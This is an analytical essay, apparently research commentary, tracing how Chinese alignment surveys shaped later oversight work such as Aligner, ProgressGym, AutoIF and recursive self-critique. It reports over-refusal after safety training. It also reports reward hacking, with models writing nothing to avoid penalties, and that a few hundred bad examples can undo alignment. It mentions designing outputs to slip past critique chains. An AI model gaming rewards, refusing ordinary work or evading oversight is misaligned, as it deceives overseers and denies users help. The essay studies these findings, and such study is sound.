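The open questions Huang and colleagues pose combine the concerns of the two surveys. They ask whether anyone can build one critic that works for every task, which would suit the search for automatic signals in the Chinese Academy of Sciences survey. They also ask how an AI assistant could help experts give reliable feedback on extremely hard tasks, which is closer to the Peking University survey's focus on human judges. However, they credit OpenAI with introducing both superalignment and weak-to-strong generalization, so their paper can be explained without either survey.

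### Where the oversight ideas came from

The Peking University survey's text on the five oversight frameworks cites 17 research papers that propose, test or extend one of the frameworks. The count excludes forum posts, background references and a proposal about privacy. By the first author's institution at the time, seven papers came from UC Berkeley, four from OpenAI, three from Anthropic, two from Google or its subsidiary DeepMind, one from MIT, and none from an institution in China.

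All seven Berkeley papers are about cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, so they are closer to a single research tradition than to seven independent sources. Of the other ten papers, nine came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

Including the forum posts would make little difference. According to its announcement, *AI Alignment* focuses mainly on academic references but also includes posts from LessWrong and other forums. The posts it cites on IDA and debate include work by Ajeya Cotra and Beth Barnes, both from the English-speaking AI safety community.

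The count covers only work cited in the Peking University survey, which may have missed relevant research in China. Shen and colleagues cite a Chinese paper on debate, by Tian Liang and others, in which language models argue so that they don't settle too early on a wrong answer. But as in the 2023 work by Yilun Du and others, the purpose is to improve the models' answers, not to help a judge.

Chinese work closer to the original proposals appeared soon afterwards. In discussing decomposition, Huang and colleagues cite a project from Huang's own group that splits competition-level programs into smaller functions. The Peking University survey cites a 2024 paper led by its own first author, Jiaming Ji, as a possible way to combine weak-to-strong generalization with IDA. That citation is in the survey's separate discussion of weak-to-strong generalization, so it is not included in the count of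 17.

### Imported ideas, rearranged priorities

The surveys can be read as carrying an American and British research agenda into China. The prominence of OpenAI's Superalignment plan in both surveys supports this reading, and so does the count in the case of the Peking University survey.

The two Chinese surveys can also be read as reordering the ideas they imported. The Peking University survey places oversight inside a larger scheme that gives ethics and governance equal standing with training. The Academy survey reorganizes much of the same material around automation.

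The case for a reordering of priorities is weaker if it means that the new priorities came from Chinese sources. On values across cultures, the Peking University survey draws on Gordon Allport's scale of six types of value, Milton Rokeach's list of 36 values and Shalom Schwartz's surveys in 20 countries, which identified ten values that people seemed to share everywhere. None of these psychologists worked in China. The Peking University survey also warns that such studies reflect their period and may not hold across times and cultures. It relies partly on a paper about extreme risks, led by the DeepMind researcher Toby Shevlane, for the idea of checking systems at every stage of their life.

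The case is stronger if it means that the authors changed the purpose of the methods they imported, as Cao and colleagues did with IDA. A researcher who learned about IDA from them might try to improve a model's reasoning without considering how a person could check it.

If the surveys mainly passed on an existing agenda, we would expect their readers to have taken up debate protocols, recursive reward modeling and experiments with human judges. If the reordering mattered, we would expect more of them to have worked on human values, governance or automatic training signals, and to have presented that work as part of the oversight problem.

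## What the Peking University authors studied next

The Peking University researchers are the people most likely to have acted on their own survey. But it is hard to tell from their later work whether the survey influenced it, because people who write a survey can list projects they have already started as promising directions. When such a project appears a few months later, the survey may only have described a plan they already had.

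### A small model that corrects a larger one

In February 2024, about three months after the first version of the survey, several of its authors proposed a way to improve a language model's answers without changing the model. This is useful for systems like GPT-4, whose internal settings outsiders can't see or adjust. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Aligner*, trained a small second model to rewrite the first model's answers:

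1. Collect about 27,000 questions and have several open models answer them.
2. Have GPT-4, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and human annotators revise the answers to make them more helpful, harmless and honest. Keep any answer that already meets the standard.
3. Warm up the small model by training it to copy answers unchanged.
4. Train it on the revisions. It sees a question and the original answer, and learns to write the revised answer.
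5. Place it after any other model, so that it rewrites each answer before the user sees it.

In step 4, training minimises the average of −log μ(c | a, q), where μ is the probability the small model assigns to the revised answer c given the question q and the original answer a. This is the usual loss for imitating good examples, with the original answer added to the input. Ji and colleagues expected a small model to be enough because it only has to improve an existing answer, not work out how to answer the question.

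They trained correctors with 2, 7 and 13 billion parameters and tested them on 11 other models. Their score is the number of comparisons the corrected answer wins minus the number it loses, divided by all comparisons, including ties. On two sets of questions about harmful subjects, the 7-billion-parameter corrector averaged 21.9% for helpfulness and 23.8% for harmlessness. The abstract gives a much higher figure for helpfulness, 68.9%, which matches the average of two other tests, empathy and summarising conversations.

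Correction raised GPT-4's scores by 17.5% for helpfulness and 26.9% for harmlessness, but lowered its score on a test of truthfulness by 1.2%. When GPT-4 instead criticised and revised its own answers, helpfulness rose more, by 26.6%, and harmlessness rose less, by 15.3%. GPT-4 had helped to write the revisions that the corrector learned to imitate, and it also helped to judge the results, so it may have favoured answers that resembled its own.

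The team estimates that ordinary RLHF on a 70-billion-parameter model needs 22.5 times as many training resources as this method. The drawback is that a second model has to run after the first for every answer.

### Does the corrector amplify anything?

By spring 2024, *AI Alignment* was describing a corrector of this kind as an "external amplifier" that could create an IDA process. *Aligner* includes one experiment with a loop. A model answered questions, the corrector rewrote the answers, and the researchers paired each rewrite with its original, marking the rewrite as preferred. They then trained the model on these pairs and repeated the process twice more. The model became safer, and its helpfulness rose in every round. The usual kind of repeated training also made the model more helpful but left its answers unsafe.

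Like IDA, the loop has an amplification step, in which the corrector improves an answer, and a distillation step, in which training teaches the model to give the improved answer directly. But it amplifies much less than IDA is meant to, because it doesn't split the question into parts for copies of the model to work on. Each round of IDA is also meant to improve the assistants, whereas here a better model doesn't make a better corrector. The researchers trained a new corrector for each round on a new batch of preference data.

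No person takes part in the loop either. Annotators only helped revise answers before training and check results afterwards. This makes the method closer to the Academy survey's more automated reading of IDA, although even that version splits up problems. A corrector given a long, faulty proof would have to find the mistake by itself. If it couldn't, it might still improve the proof's tone while leaving the mistake in place.

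*Aligner* also presents the method as a form of weak-to-strong generalization. Ji and colleagues trained models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on corrected answers and compared each with its original version. Training the models simply to imitate the corrected answers improved all three. In this comparison, the largest scored 8.2% for helpfulness and 61.6% for harmlessness. RLHF on the same data made the smallest model far less helpful, at −38.9%, because it learned to give cautious, uninformative answers.

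Two features of the experiment weaken the comparison with Burns and colleagues. The "weak" corrector had learned partly from GPT-4 and a 70-billion-parameter model, so some of its ability came from strong teachers. The original answers in the training set came from a 7-billion-parameter model, so larger students learned from corrections to that model's answers rather than to their own. The results also don't include a ceiling model trained on correct labels, so they can't show how much of the performance gap the students recovered.

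The idea probably came from OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiments, which Burns and colleagues had published only two months earlier. *Aligner* describes its approach as a variation on those experiments, and its first title ended with the words "weak-to-strong correction". The survey then added *Aligner* to its own account of the field, so on this point the research changed the survey.

In *Stream Aligner* (2025), a later variant, the corrector works one sentence at a time, copying sentences that are good enough and rewriting the rest. Fixing an early mistake can help the larger model use knowledge it already has, so the result depends less on the corrector's own ability, though mistakes the corrector doesn't detect still get through.

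### Feedback that carries more than a choice

Two of the group's projects from 2024 take up the survey's call for richer feedback, in different ways.

The first is meant to get more out of the choices that annotators have already made. A language model that receives only one score for a whole answer may learn to refuse every awkward question. In *Sequence to Sequence Reward Modeling*, Zhou, Ji and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model that produces text instead of a score. Given either the rejected answer or the chosen one, it learns to write the chosen answer. Zhou and colleagues note that *Aligner* uses a similar approach.

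Reinforcement learning still needs numbers, so the method compares the two texts piece by piece. Suppose a language model summarises a conversation as "Ann meets Bob on Thursday after lunch", and the reward model would have written "Ann meets Bob on Friday". Treating each word as one piece, the scores are:

- Each of the first four words matches, and earns +1.
- "Thursday" is the first difference, and earns −1.
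- For each later word, the reward model reads the summary so far, including the mistake, and predicts what comes next. A word that differs from the prediction earns −1, and a word that matches earns 0.

With this method, the language model learns which part of its answer was wrong. Zhou and colleagues tested it on models with 2 and 7 billion parameters, using safety conversations and two kinds of summary. With GPT-4 as the judge, the method had an average win rate of 76.9% over ordinary RLHF. It also reduced refusals. Ordinary safety training lowered the smaller model's helpfulness score from −3.45 to −9.57, while the new method lowered it only to −4.14 and produced safer answers.

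The scores still allowed reward hacking. When the researchers removed the positive scores, the models could avoid wrong words by writing nothing. The smaller model did so 68.5% of the time, and the larger one 86%.

Zhou and colleagues present the lack of new annotation as an advantage, and it does lower the cost. But the survey had called for richer human input, and this reward model learns only from choices people had already made. If annotators preferred the elegant, faulty proof to the clumsy, correct one, the model would learn to turn the correct proof into the faulty one and would give word-by-word instructions for doing so.

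The second project, *Align Anything* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), did collect new input. The survey had suggested studying RLHF on more than text, and this project worked with text, images, audio and video. The authors, who now included people from Huawei, the AI company Baichuan and Alibaba's shopping business, built a dataset of 200,000 human preferences covering eight kinds of task. It also includes written comments that point out faults in an answer and suggest improvements.

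The team had a practical reason to want written comments, since annotators agreed more often about images and sounds when they used them. Ten annotators compared 100 pairs of answers for each kind of task. Without comments, they agreed 73.2% of the time on plain text, but only 62.5% on questions about images and 58.7% on sounds generated from a description. With comments, agreement rose to 70.5% for the image questions and 64.3% for the sounds, and hardly changed for text.

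Agreement does not guarantee accuracy, however. The comments came partly from AI models, and a confident comment could lead several people to the same wrong answer. To test whether comments improve judgments, researchers would need tasks with known answers, as in the sandwiching experiments by Bowman and colleagues.

The training method goes on to use the comments like this:

1. Train a feedback model to write comments like those in the dataset.
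2. Have the main model answer a new prompt.
3. Have the feedback model comment on the answer.
4. Have the main model rewrite its answer with the comment in view.
5. Treat the rewrite as better than the original, and train the main model on many such pairs.

On one set of questions about images, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 90.0 before training. Training it on people's choices with direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model, lowered the score to 88.2. DPO on the pairs made with comments raised it to 97.4. Ji and colleagues report an average improvement 5.83 times that of the baseline, but this ratio is a poor guide to the size of the gains because some baseline gains were tiny. On a video test where the model started at 3.01, the baseline gain was 0.02 and the gain with comments was 0.28, which is 14 times as large but still small.

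The main model's rewrites beat its original answers 57% to 67% of the time when it used the trained critic's comments, but only 33% to 48% of the time when it commented on its own answers without this training. This supports using human comments, since people helped teach the critic what to look for. The team acknowledges that its 45 annotators were not diverse enough. It also had no open model that could handle every medium, so it tested the method on a few combinations of media at a time.

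The group continued this line of work in *Generative RLHF-V* (Zhou, Ji and colleagues, 2025), which argues that reward models for images and text that produce only a score are inaccurate, generalize poorly and are hard to interpret. The paper instead uses a model that reasons about two answers before choosing between them. That choice does not yet give either answer a reward, so the paper proposes a two-stage process that combines this kind of reward model with RLHF. An overseer could read the model's reasons, although a model can write plausible reasons for a wrong choice.

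These projects fit the survey's call for richer feedback fairly well. The call appeared in the spring of 2024, and the first project appeared that September. But the projects use richer feedback mainly to produce better training data. The survey's example was an evaluator who could mistake a false proof for a valid one, and neither of the 2024 projects tests an evaluator in that position.

### Why alignment comes undone

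Better feedback is of limited use if its effects don't last, and the survey asked how developers could keep a model safe after further training. Even harmless training data can weaken a model's safeguards. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation called elasticity. Models tend to keep the behavior they learned from the enormous body of text they were first trained on, and after alignment they return to it quickly when someone trains them in the opposite direction.

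The argument uses the fact that a model that predicts text well can also compress it. A word that the model expected with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit to store, and one it expected with probability 1/8 takes 3 bits. Training on several datasets is then like compressing all of them at once with limited capacity. Let D₁ be the original text, D₂ the much smaller set of alignment examples, and D₃ a small amount of later training data. As D₃ grows, the model gets worse at compressing both D₁ and D₂. The theorem says that, up to a constant factor,

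rate of decline on D₂ = k × rate of decline on D₁, where k = |D₁| / |D₂|.

If the original text is 10,000 times as large as the alignment data, the model loses its alignment training roughly 10,000 times as fast as it loses what it learned from the original text. The authors compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end, with the larger dataset as the stiffer spring. The same pull stretches the stiffer spring much less.

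The proof assumes that the data follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few patterns are very common and most are rare. Ji and colleagues name this assumption as the main limitation of their theory, so much of the evidence has to come from the experiments.

To test for resistance, they trained a model on example answers and saved three successive versions. They then trained an earlier version on a later one's answers, and the later version on the earlier one's. Training the later version on the earlier one's answers gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons, across three models and three datasets. Some differences were clear, such as 0.159 against 0.202, but one was only 0.1719 against 0.1721. The loss also depends on how predictable the target answers are, so it may be lower partly because the earlier version wrote simpler text.

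The second experiment is more persuasive. The researchers trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models trained on more safe answers started out safer, but they deteriorated faster and ended up worse. The same happened with positive and negative film reviews. Larger models deteriorated faster at first, as did models trained on more text before alignment. The researchers tested models of up to 7 billion parameters and did not follow any model through its whole development.

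Elasticity raises a problem that better oversight can't solve. Even if the annotators catch the mistake on page four and the developer trains a model that writes honest proofs, someone with access to the model could undo much of that training with a few hundred bad examples. Ji and colleagues therefore worry about models that companies release for anyone to modify. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) later extended the idea of elasticity from whole datasets to individual training examples.

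The survey and the elasticity paper may have a common origin, since both cite work by Xiangyu Qi and others on how easily further training weakens a model's safeguards. Anyone who had read that work would have had good reason to ask why this happens, whether or not the question appeared in the survey.

### Learning from past changes in values

Of the survey's suggestions, the one that most closely matches a paper by the group is that AI systems might imitate moral progress. *ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) starts from the problem that RLHF trains models on people's current preferences. In a society that accepted slavery, RLHF would have produced assistants that accepted it too, and they might have made slavery harder to abolish. Qiu and colleagues call this risk value lock-in.

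To study it, they collected 38 gigabytes of text from the years 1221 to 2022 and trained two versions of Llama 3 on each of nine centuries. The resulting 18 models stand in for people of the past. The researchers measure a model's values with 5,104 questions, which reduce to 19 numbers describing such things as how it chooses between two moral rules. They then set three tasks for an AI system that learns from the historical models:

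- Follow: keep up with human values as they change from one century to the next.
- Predict: get close to the values of later centuries before seeing them.
- Coevolve: influence the historical models through conversation without holding back their development.

The simplest method retrains the system on each new century's preferences. The alternative extrapolates from past centuries and trains the system on the predicted preferences. For example, if 80% of people approved of a practice in one century and 60% in the next, a straight line predicts 40% in the century after that.

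Extrapolation beat simple retraining only some of the time. When the researchers used DPO, retraining did slightly better at following and even at predicting, where its best score was 31.7, against 30.1 for the more sophisticated form of extrapolation. Extrapolation did better at coevolving, by 39.0 to 36.7. When they used RLHF, it damaged the model so badly in the coevolving task that they couldn't score it. Qiu and colleagues call the results exploratory and far from conclusive.

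Qiu and colleagues say they make no assumption about the direction of moral progress, but the last two tasks reward a system for being close to the values of later centuries. If a society became crueller, a system that predicted the cruelty would score well. The evidence is also narrow, because more than 99.9% of the documents are in English. Qiu and colleagues also found that the historical models reflect past trends in values only to a limited extent.

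*ProgressGym* fits the survey's call for work on values better than it fits the survey's oversight frameworks, but the publication dates don't show whether the call or the project came first. The survey's passage on moral progress appeared in the spring of 2024 and *ProgressGym* in June, and Tianyi Qiu was a lead author of both. Because the project involved cleaning eight centuries of text, it was probably under way when the passage was written.

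Conversations with researchers abroad may also have influenced the project. Qiu and colleagues thank Micah Carroll, Stephen Casper, Adam Gleave and others in the English-speaking research community for discussions before it began.

### Work the group had already started

Much of the later research grew out of projects that predate the survey. In July 2023, the group released BeaverTails, a dataset of questions and answers with separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. It contains 333,963 labeled question-answer pairs and 361,903 expert comparisons. In October 2023, the same month as the survey, the group published Safe RLHF, which trains one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, then trains the language model to be as helpful as possible while keeping harm below a limit.

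BeaverTails and Safe RLHF already treated a single preference as too crude a measure of what people want. Someone may prefer an answer because it is useful even though it is dangerous, and one choice can't record both facts. So the group was working on more informative feedback well before the survey's conclusion recommended it.

The later papers also reuse the earlier materials. *Aligner* trains on a related safety dataset and tests on BeaverTails. *Sequence to Sequence Reward Modeling* uses that safety dataset and the Safe RLHF code. *Language Models Resist Alignment* tests for elasticity with BeaverTails and measures safety with the Safe RLHF harm model. The annotation process in *Align Anything* follows the one used for the safety dataset. With this much data, code and experience managing annotators, the laboratory would probably have kept studying preferences even if it had never written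 a survey.

### How the papers cite the survey

Four of the authors' papers cite the survey, but only *ProgressGym* uses it to support part of its argument. If the survey had given the authors a reason to start a project, they could have said so in their papers.

| Paper | What it cites the survey for | Another influence it names |
|---|---|---|
| *Aligner* | Alignment has attracted attention; how to supervise very advanced AI | The weak-to-strong experiments at OpenAI |
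| *Sequence to Sequence Reward Modeling* | An example of work on alignment techniques | *Aligner*, for a similar training approach |
| *Language Models Resist Alignment* | The general aim of alignment methods | Studies in which further training weakened safeguards |
| *ProgressGym* | Imitating moral progress is technically feasible | Work by Micah Carroll and others on AI and changing preferences |

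*Align Anything* credits Constitutional AI as the inspiration for its two main steps, writing feedback and revising answers. Even the citation in *ProgressGym* is only modest evidence of the survey's influence. It shows that Qiu and colleagues thought the survey supported their plan, but they may have made the plan first.

### Oversight with a person in charge

In 2025 the group took up some of the survey's other oversight concerns, with work on AI deception and on debate with images. But none of the papers described here implements the more demanding oversight methods that the survey explains at length.

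None of these papers runs IDA with a person in the loop, which would be slow and expensive because the person has to take part in every round. *Aligner* replaces the person with a model that costs little to run. This makes the loop practical but removes the human judgment that IDA was supposed to extend.

Recursive reward modeling fares slightly better. In *Aligner*, GPT-4 compared answers and explained its reasoning before annotators checked its verdicts. AI models also helped people annotate the data for *Align Anything*. This is one layer of AI help with evaluation, whereas the survey's city-planning example needs several. *Aligner*'s annotators agreed with the research team 80% of the time, but that figure doesn't measure how often GPT-4's explanation had misled both.

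*ProgressGym* only distantly resembles cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). In both, an AI system has to infer human values that it can't observe directly. But in CIRL the system and the person share a goal, while in *ProgressGym* the researchers choose the goal, and a language model trained on old books takes the person's place.

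## What the Academy and Alibaba authors studied next

Researchers from two employers with different needs wrote the Academy survey. Keming Lu and Bowen Yu worked at Alibaba on Qwen, the company's family of language models, and looked for training data that nobody had to label. Boxi Cao, Xinyu Lu, Hongyu Lin, Xianpei Han and Le Sun worked at the Academy's Institute of Software, where several of the survey team began studying models that criticise answers. In early 2025 this work led to an experiment in which people judged AI answers to questions that were too hard for most of the participants. None of the Peking University papers described above had included such an experiment.

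### Instructions that a program can check

In June 2024, the same month as the survey, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-play with Execution Feedback*, described AutoIF, a way to teach a model to follow instructions without human labels. Keming Lu and Bowen Yu were among the authors. A short program can check many instructions, such as a request to keep an answer under 20 characters, so the team had language models write the programs:

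1. People write a small set of instructions with one constraint each, and a model writes variations on them.
2. The model writes several checking programs for each instruction, and test cases for the programs. The team keeps a program only if it runs and gets more than half the test cases right, and keeps a test case only if more than half the programs agree with it.
3. The model translates each program back into an instruction. If a second model finds that this contradicts the original, the team throws the instruction out.
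4. The team attaches the remaining instructions to real questions from users and has the model write several answers to each.
5. Answers that pass the programs become examples to imitate, and pairs of passing and failing answers become preference data.

The third step is meant to catch a program that runs correctly but does the wrong task, such as counting words when the instruction was about characters. The model also scores how well each question and instruction fit together, because some pairs are impossible to satisfy, such as a request for a news article with a limit of two words.

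In the Academy survey's terms, running the programs is environment feedback. The votes in step 2 are closer to an inductive bias, because they rely on the assumption that most of the model's programs are right.

Dong and colleagues tested AutoIF on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that code can check. The share of instructions followed rose from 86.9% to 88.0% for a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters, and from 88.8% to 90.4% for a Llama model with 70 billion. They call AutoIF "a novel scalable oversight method", but people can already check simple requirements such as a length of 20 characters, so on these tasks it only makes oversight less expensive.

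The FollowBench results matter more for oversight because the benchmark includes open-ended instructions that code can't check, so GPT-4 has to judge the answers. The same Qwen model improved from 62.9% to 67.5%, which suggests that training on easily checked instructions also helped with others. But GPT-4, the stronger supervisor, produced better training data than Qwen only for the kind of instruction that code can check. With GPT-4's data, a 7-billion-parameter model went from handling 43.6% of IFEval prompts correctly to 59.5%, compared with 46.6% with Qwen's data. On FollowBench, the same model scored 55.7% with GPT-4's data and 56.6% with Qwen's.

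### From the paper to a released Qwen model

Dong and colleagues report that the Qwen team had already used AutoIF in the released, open-source Qwen2-Instruct model, so they ran their own experiments on an earlier internal version. They don't say how much of the released model's performance came from the method. The best available guide is the internal 72-billion-parameter version, which gained about one point on IFEval and five on FollowBench.

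The survey can't have caused this, because Cao and colleagues posted it on 3 June and Alibaba had already used the method in a released model when the AutoIF paper appeared later that month. Lu and Yu must have worked on the survey and the AutoIF paper at the same time. The AutoIF paper cites the survey as background, for instance for the point that learning from the results of running code is common in automated alignment.

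Alibaba also had a commercial reason to want its own source of training data. Dong and colleagues complain that relying on proprietary models limits what the student model can learn and subjects developers to OpenAI's terms of use.

Lu and Yu also co-wrote the technical report on Qwen2.5, the next generation of models. That shows they stayed close to the company's main product, but being listed among dozens of authors doesn't show which of their research methods the team used. No comparable statement links the Academy group's work on critique to a released Qwen model, though the group used Qwen models as test subjects.

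### Training a model to find its own mistakes

In *Critic-CoT* (August 2024), Zheng, Lou and colleagues trained a model to check its own mathematics step by step. Five of the survey's 13 authors, including Boxi Cao, worked on the paper with researchers from the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu.

Their method needs the correct final answer to each training problem, but nobody has to read the solutions. A critic, at first GPT-4 Turbo, marks each step as right or wrong. If it finds a wrong step, a model rewrites the solution from there. The team keeps a critique of a wrong solution only if it finds an error and the rewrite reaches the correct answer, and a critique of a right solution only if it finds no error. Otherwise the critic tries again. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model is then trained on these critiques and produces a second batch by criticising its own work. GPT-4 Turbo is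 used when it keeps failing.

This combines imitation of a stronger model with feedback from a model that checks each step, two of the survey's signal sources. It also builds such checkers automatically and uses written critiques in training, as the survey recommends.

The rule for keeping critiques can select the wrong ones. If a solution makes two mistakes that cancel out, its final answer is right, so the team discards a critique that correctly points out the first mistake and trains on one that approves the solution. The method also needs a final answer to compare, which rules out most proofs.

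On 500 competition problems, training raised the Llama model's accuracy from 50.4% to 57.6% without any critiques at test time. Letting it criticise and correct its answers added only 0.2 points. Its critiques were more useful for filtering answers. When the trained model made 512 attempts at each problem, the most common answer was right 65.4% of the time, which rose to 68.4% when the attempts it marked wrong were discarded. Learning to criticise seems to have improved the model's mathematics more than its ability to correct its own work.

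The survey had also asked whether the ability to criticise carries over to unfamiliar kinds of task. Zheng and colleagues tested this and got mixed results. After training on competition mathematics, the model's score on a collection of standardised exams rose from 56.6% to 59.8%, and to 63.7% when it could correct itself. Its score on programming problems rose from 76.2% to 84.8% with correction. But training on easier school problems lowered the exam score to 54.7%, and self-correction recovered less than a percentage point of that loss.

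These experiments are as close as the Academy group came to carrying out the survey's programme. Zheng and colleagues call self-criticism a possible solution to scalable oversight, citing a 2024 work by Cao and others that is probably the survey. But their purpose was to make a model reason better without costly annotation. They contrast this aim with that of CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that helps human labellers find errors, and they connect CriticGPT to recursive reward modeling.

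A model can also reach the right verdict for bad reasons. In *RealCritic* (2025), Tang, Li, Xiao and others examined an existing critique benchmark and found that 55.4% of the verdicts were correct, but 68.8% of the critiques were of low quality. Most of the models they tested did worse after criticising their own work, according to The Decoder's *Most AI models fail at self-criticism, but OpenAI's o1-mini keeps getting better*. All of them improved when they criticised one another's work. Over several rounds, most models stopped improving or got worse after the first round. OpenAI's o1-mini improved for three rounds, and a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model also kept improving, though from a lower level.

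Another January 2025 paper, on a "self-evolving critic", has "scalable oversight" in its title, and its author list begins with the same three surnames. It also lists a B. Yu next to people who share names with members of the Qwen team. B. Yu is probably Bowen Yu, which would mean the Alibaba side of the survey was working on critique too.

### Judging a critique instead of an answer

In February 2025 two of the survey's authors, Xinyu Lu and Yaojie Lu, joined Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*. (The lead author, Xueru Wen, had also worked on *Critic-CoT*. The Wen of Anthropic's weak-to-strong project is someone else.)

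RLHF relies on answers being easier to judge than to write. Critiques are also written, so Wen and colleagues suggest that judging a critique should be easier than writing one, and that judging that judgment should be easier still. Someone who can't review a long proof might be able to assess a critic's complaint about one step, because the critic has already identified which step to check.

Their guidelines for annotators include a reading question about traditional crafts. One option mentions medical pottery, while the passage mentions only pottery for the kitchen. The chain works like this:

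1. **Answers.** Two people answer separately and explain why. One picks an option about farm tools, and the other picks the pottery option and quotes the passage.
2. **Critiques.** A critic reads both answers, compares the reasoning and gives an answer of their own. A second critic does the same. Both choose pottery, but one of them makes a weak argument about the farm tools.
3. **Critiques of critiques.** A further judge reads everything so far, notices the weak argument, sees that it doesn't affect the conclusion, and chooses pottery.
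4. **The next level.** Another judge compares two of these judgments, and so on.

At every level people give an answer to the original question, and they can reject everything below them and choose something new.

The team recruited 32 people with bachelor's degrees, most of whom had worked full-time as annotators. They answered 64 multiple-choice questions in each of five subjects, with up to 20 minutes per question at each stage. Most of the questions came from Chinese university entrance, English and civil service exams.

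A judge at the third stage draws on two answers and two critiques, so the process takes five pieces of work, including the judgment. For the same effort, the team could have collected five answers and taken the most common one, or collected two answers and three critiques and taken a vote of the critics. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly with each method.

| Subject | One answer | One critique | One critique of critiques | Vote of five answers | Vote of three critiques |
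|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1 | 58.1 | 60.9 | 55.8 | 60.8 |
| Mathematics | 66.3 | 82.5 | 90.6 | 81.8 | 86.6 |
| Chinese reading | 71.6 | 78.7 | 84.4 | 79.7 | 84.4 |
| Figure puzzles | 65.0 | 75.0 | 79.7 | 78.1 | 77.1 |
| Civil service questions | 69.7 | 84.4 | 85.9 | 83.6 | 84.9 |

Accuracy rises across the first three columns in every subject, but most of the advantage of the extra level disappears when effort is equal. In English and Chinese reading, a critique of critiques does essentially no better than a vote of three critics. Its largest lead over the better of the two votes is four points, in mathematics. With 64 questions, that is a difference of two or three questions, which could easily be due to chance.

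The last judges did contribute something. Wen and colleagues compared them with a rule that takes the most common answer among the two answers and two critiques the judges had read, and the judges were more accurate in all five subjects. In mathematics, they were right 90.6% of the time, against 81.3% for the rule.

The team added one more level in two subjects. Accuracy reached 67.2% in English reading and 93.8% in mathematics, two or three more correct answers than the best vote for the same effort. People also felt more confident at each level. They took about 14 minutes instead of 18 in English, while the time hardly changed in mathematics.

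These results support the idea that people do better when they can build on one another's criticism, but they are weaker evidence that a critique is easier to judge than an answer. The judges could see the question and both answers, and the researchers scored them on whether they answered the question correctly, not on whether they picked the better critique. A judge could have scored just as well by ignoring the critiques and using the two answers to solve the problem. The critics also had no reason to deceive anyone.

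### When people judge an AI's critiques

Wen and colleagues then gave the same annotators questions that were too hard for most of them. These were the last two multiple-choice problems from university entrance papers in mathematics, and reading questions from an exam for English majors. A Qwen2.5 model answered the questions, critiqued its answers, and then critiqued those critiques. The annotators judged its last output.

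Each main figure below is the percentage that people got right, and the figure in brackets is the accuracy of the AI output they were judging.

| Test and size of model | Person alone | Judging AI answers | Judging AI critiques | Judging AI critiques of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7 billion | 43.8 | 53.1 (46.1) | 56.3 (47.7) | 54.7 (50.8) |
| Mathematics, 72 billion | 43.8 | 68.8 (63.3) | 70.3 (61.7) | 65.6 (64.1) |
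| English, 7 billion | 34.4 | 59.4 (52.3) | 67.2 (61.7) | 64.1 (64.8) |
| English, 72 billion | 34.4 | 67.2 (65.6) | 64.1 (65.6) | 71.9 (68.0) |

People who did worse than the AI alone could usually improve on its performance when they acted as judges, which is what an overseer has to do. Wen and colleagues describe this improvement as consistent, but the table has two exceptions, both in English.

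Most of the improvement came from seeing the AI's answers. With the larger model, this raised people's accuracy in mathematics from 43.8% to 68.8%. Critiques then added between 1.6 and 7.8 points in three of the four rows and lowered accuracy by 3.1 points in the other. The last level of critique made people less accurate in three of the four rows. So the steady improvement in the first experiment, where people criticised people, did not continue when a model criticised its own work.

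The team reports no result for voting, which takes the most common of several AI answers, so it's hard to know whether any gain came from the person or the extra AI work. The researchers also left out questions that a model always got right or always got wrong, which is sensible because identical outputs leave nothing to compare. But people most need to notice mistakes on the questions a model always gets wrong, and neither the answers nor the critiques are likely to point to those mistakes.

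### When another AI makes the final judgment

The AI-only experiments used mathematics problems with known answers, so that the team could measure how good the supervision was. One Qwen model answered each problem and criticised its own work, and a second Qwen model gave the final critique. The researchers trained a reward model on those final critiques and had it choose the best of several answers to each of 512 test problems. They scored it with a measure they call performance recovered (PR):

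PR = share of problems where the reward model picks a right answer / share where at least one of the answers is right

If at least one answer is right on 80% of the problems, and the reward model picks a right one on 60% of all the problems, PR is 0.75. PR is more lenient than the similarly named measure in OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiments, because a reward model that picks answers at random can still get a respectable score.

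Longer chains of self-criticism generally helped when the model under supervision was larger than the 7-billion-parameter critic. When the critic was stronger, it did better judging the answers directly. Wen and colleagues suggest a weak model's criticism of itself can mislead a stronger critic. The pattern is encouraging for oversight, where the critic will be the weaker party, but it also means the method depends on the stronger model criticising itself honestly.

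Results were less encouraging in other tests. Across five benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge and truthfulness, existing models' critiques did not reliably beat their original answers at any level. On one set of difficult general questions, the score of Google's Gemma 2 model rose from 22.3% to 33.0% with a first critique, then fell to 32.3% and 31.8% with the next two levels. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model improved at every level, but only from 34.7% to 36.8% overall. Wen and colleagues think models are trained on too few critiques, the shortage *Critic-CoT* had tried to address.

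### How recursive critique differs from recursive reward modeling

Recursive critique and recursive reward modeling (RRM) both give a person AI help with evaluation. Wen and colleagues compare recursive critique to managers reviewing their subordinates' assessments, much as Leike and colleagues had done for RRM. Each round of RRM trains a new agent, whereas recursive critique revisits the same question at each level, with more commentary attached and no training between levels.

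The person's role also differs. In RRM, she has some reason to trust her AI helpers because she trained the first of them on work she could judge alone. In the recursive critique experiments with AI answers, she joins only at the last step and sees only what the model has written. If both of the model's critiques miss a mistake on page four of a proof, she gets no sign that it is there.

The experiments with people did not include training a reward model. The AI-only experiments did, after the chain had finished, but in those another AI made the final judgment.

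Wen and colleagues say their method differs from debate because their critics don't gain when someone else loses. This removes the incentive to invent objections, but also to expose mistakes. None of their experiments included a model trying to fool the judge. They acknowledge that the method could create false confidence and that someone might design outputs to get past a chain of critiques.

### Where the idea came from

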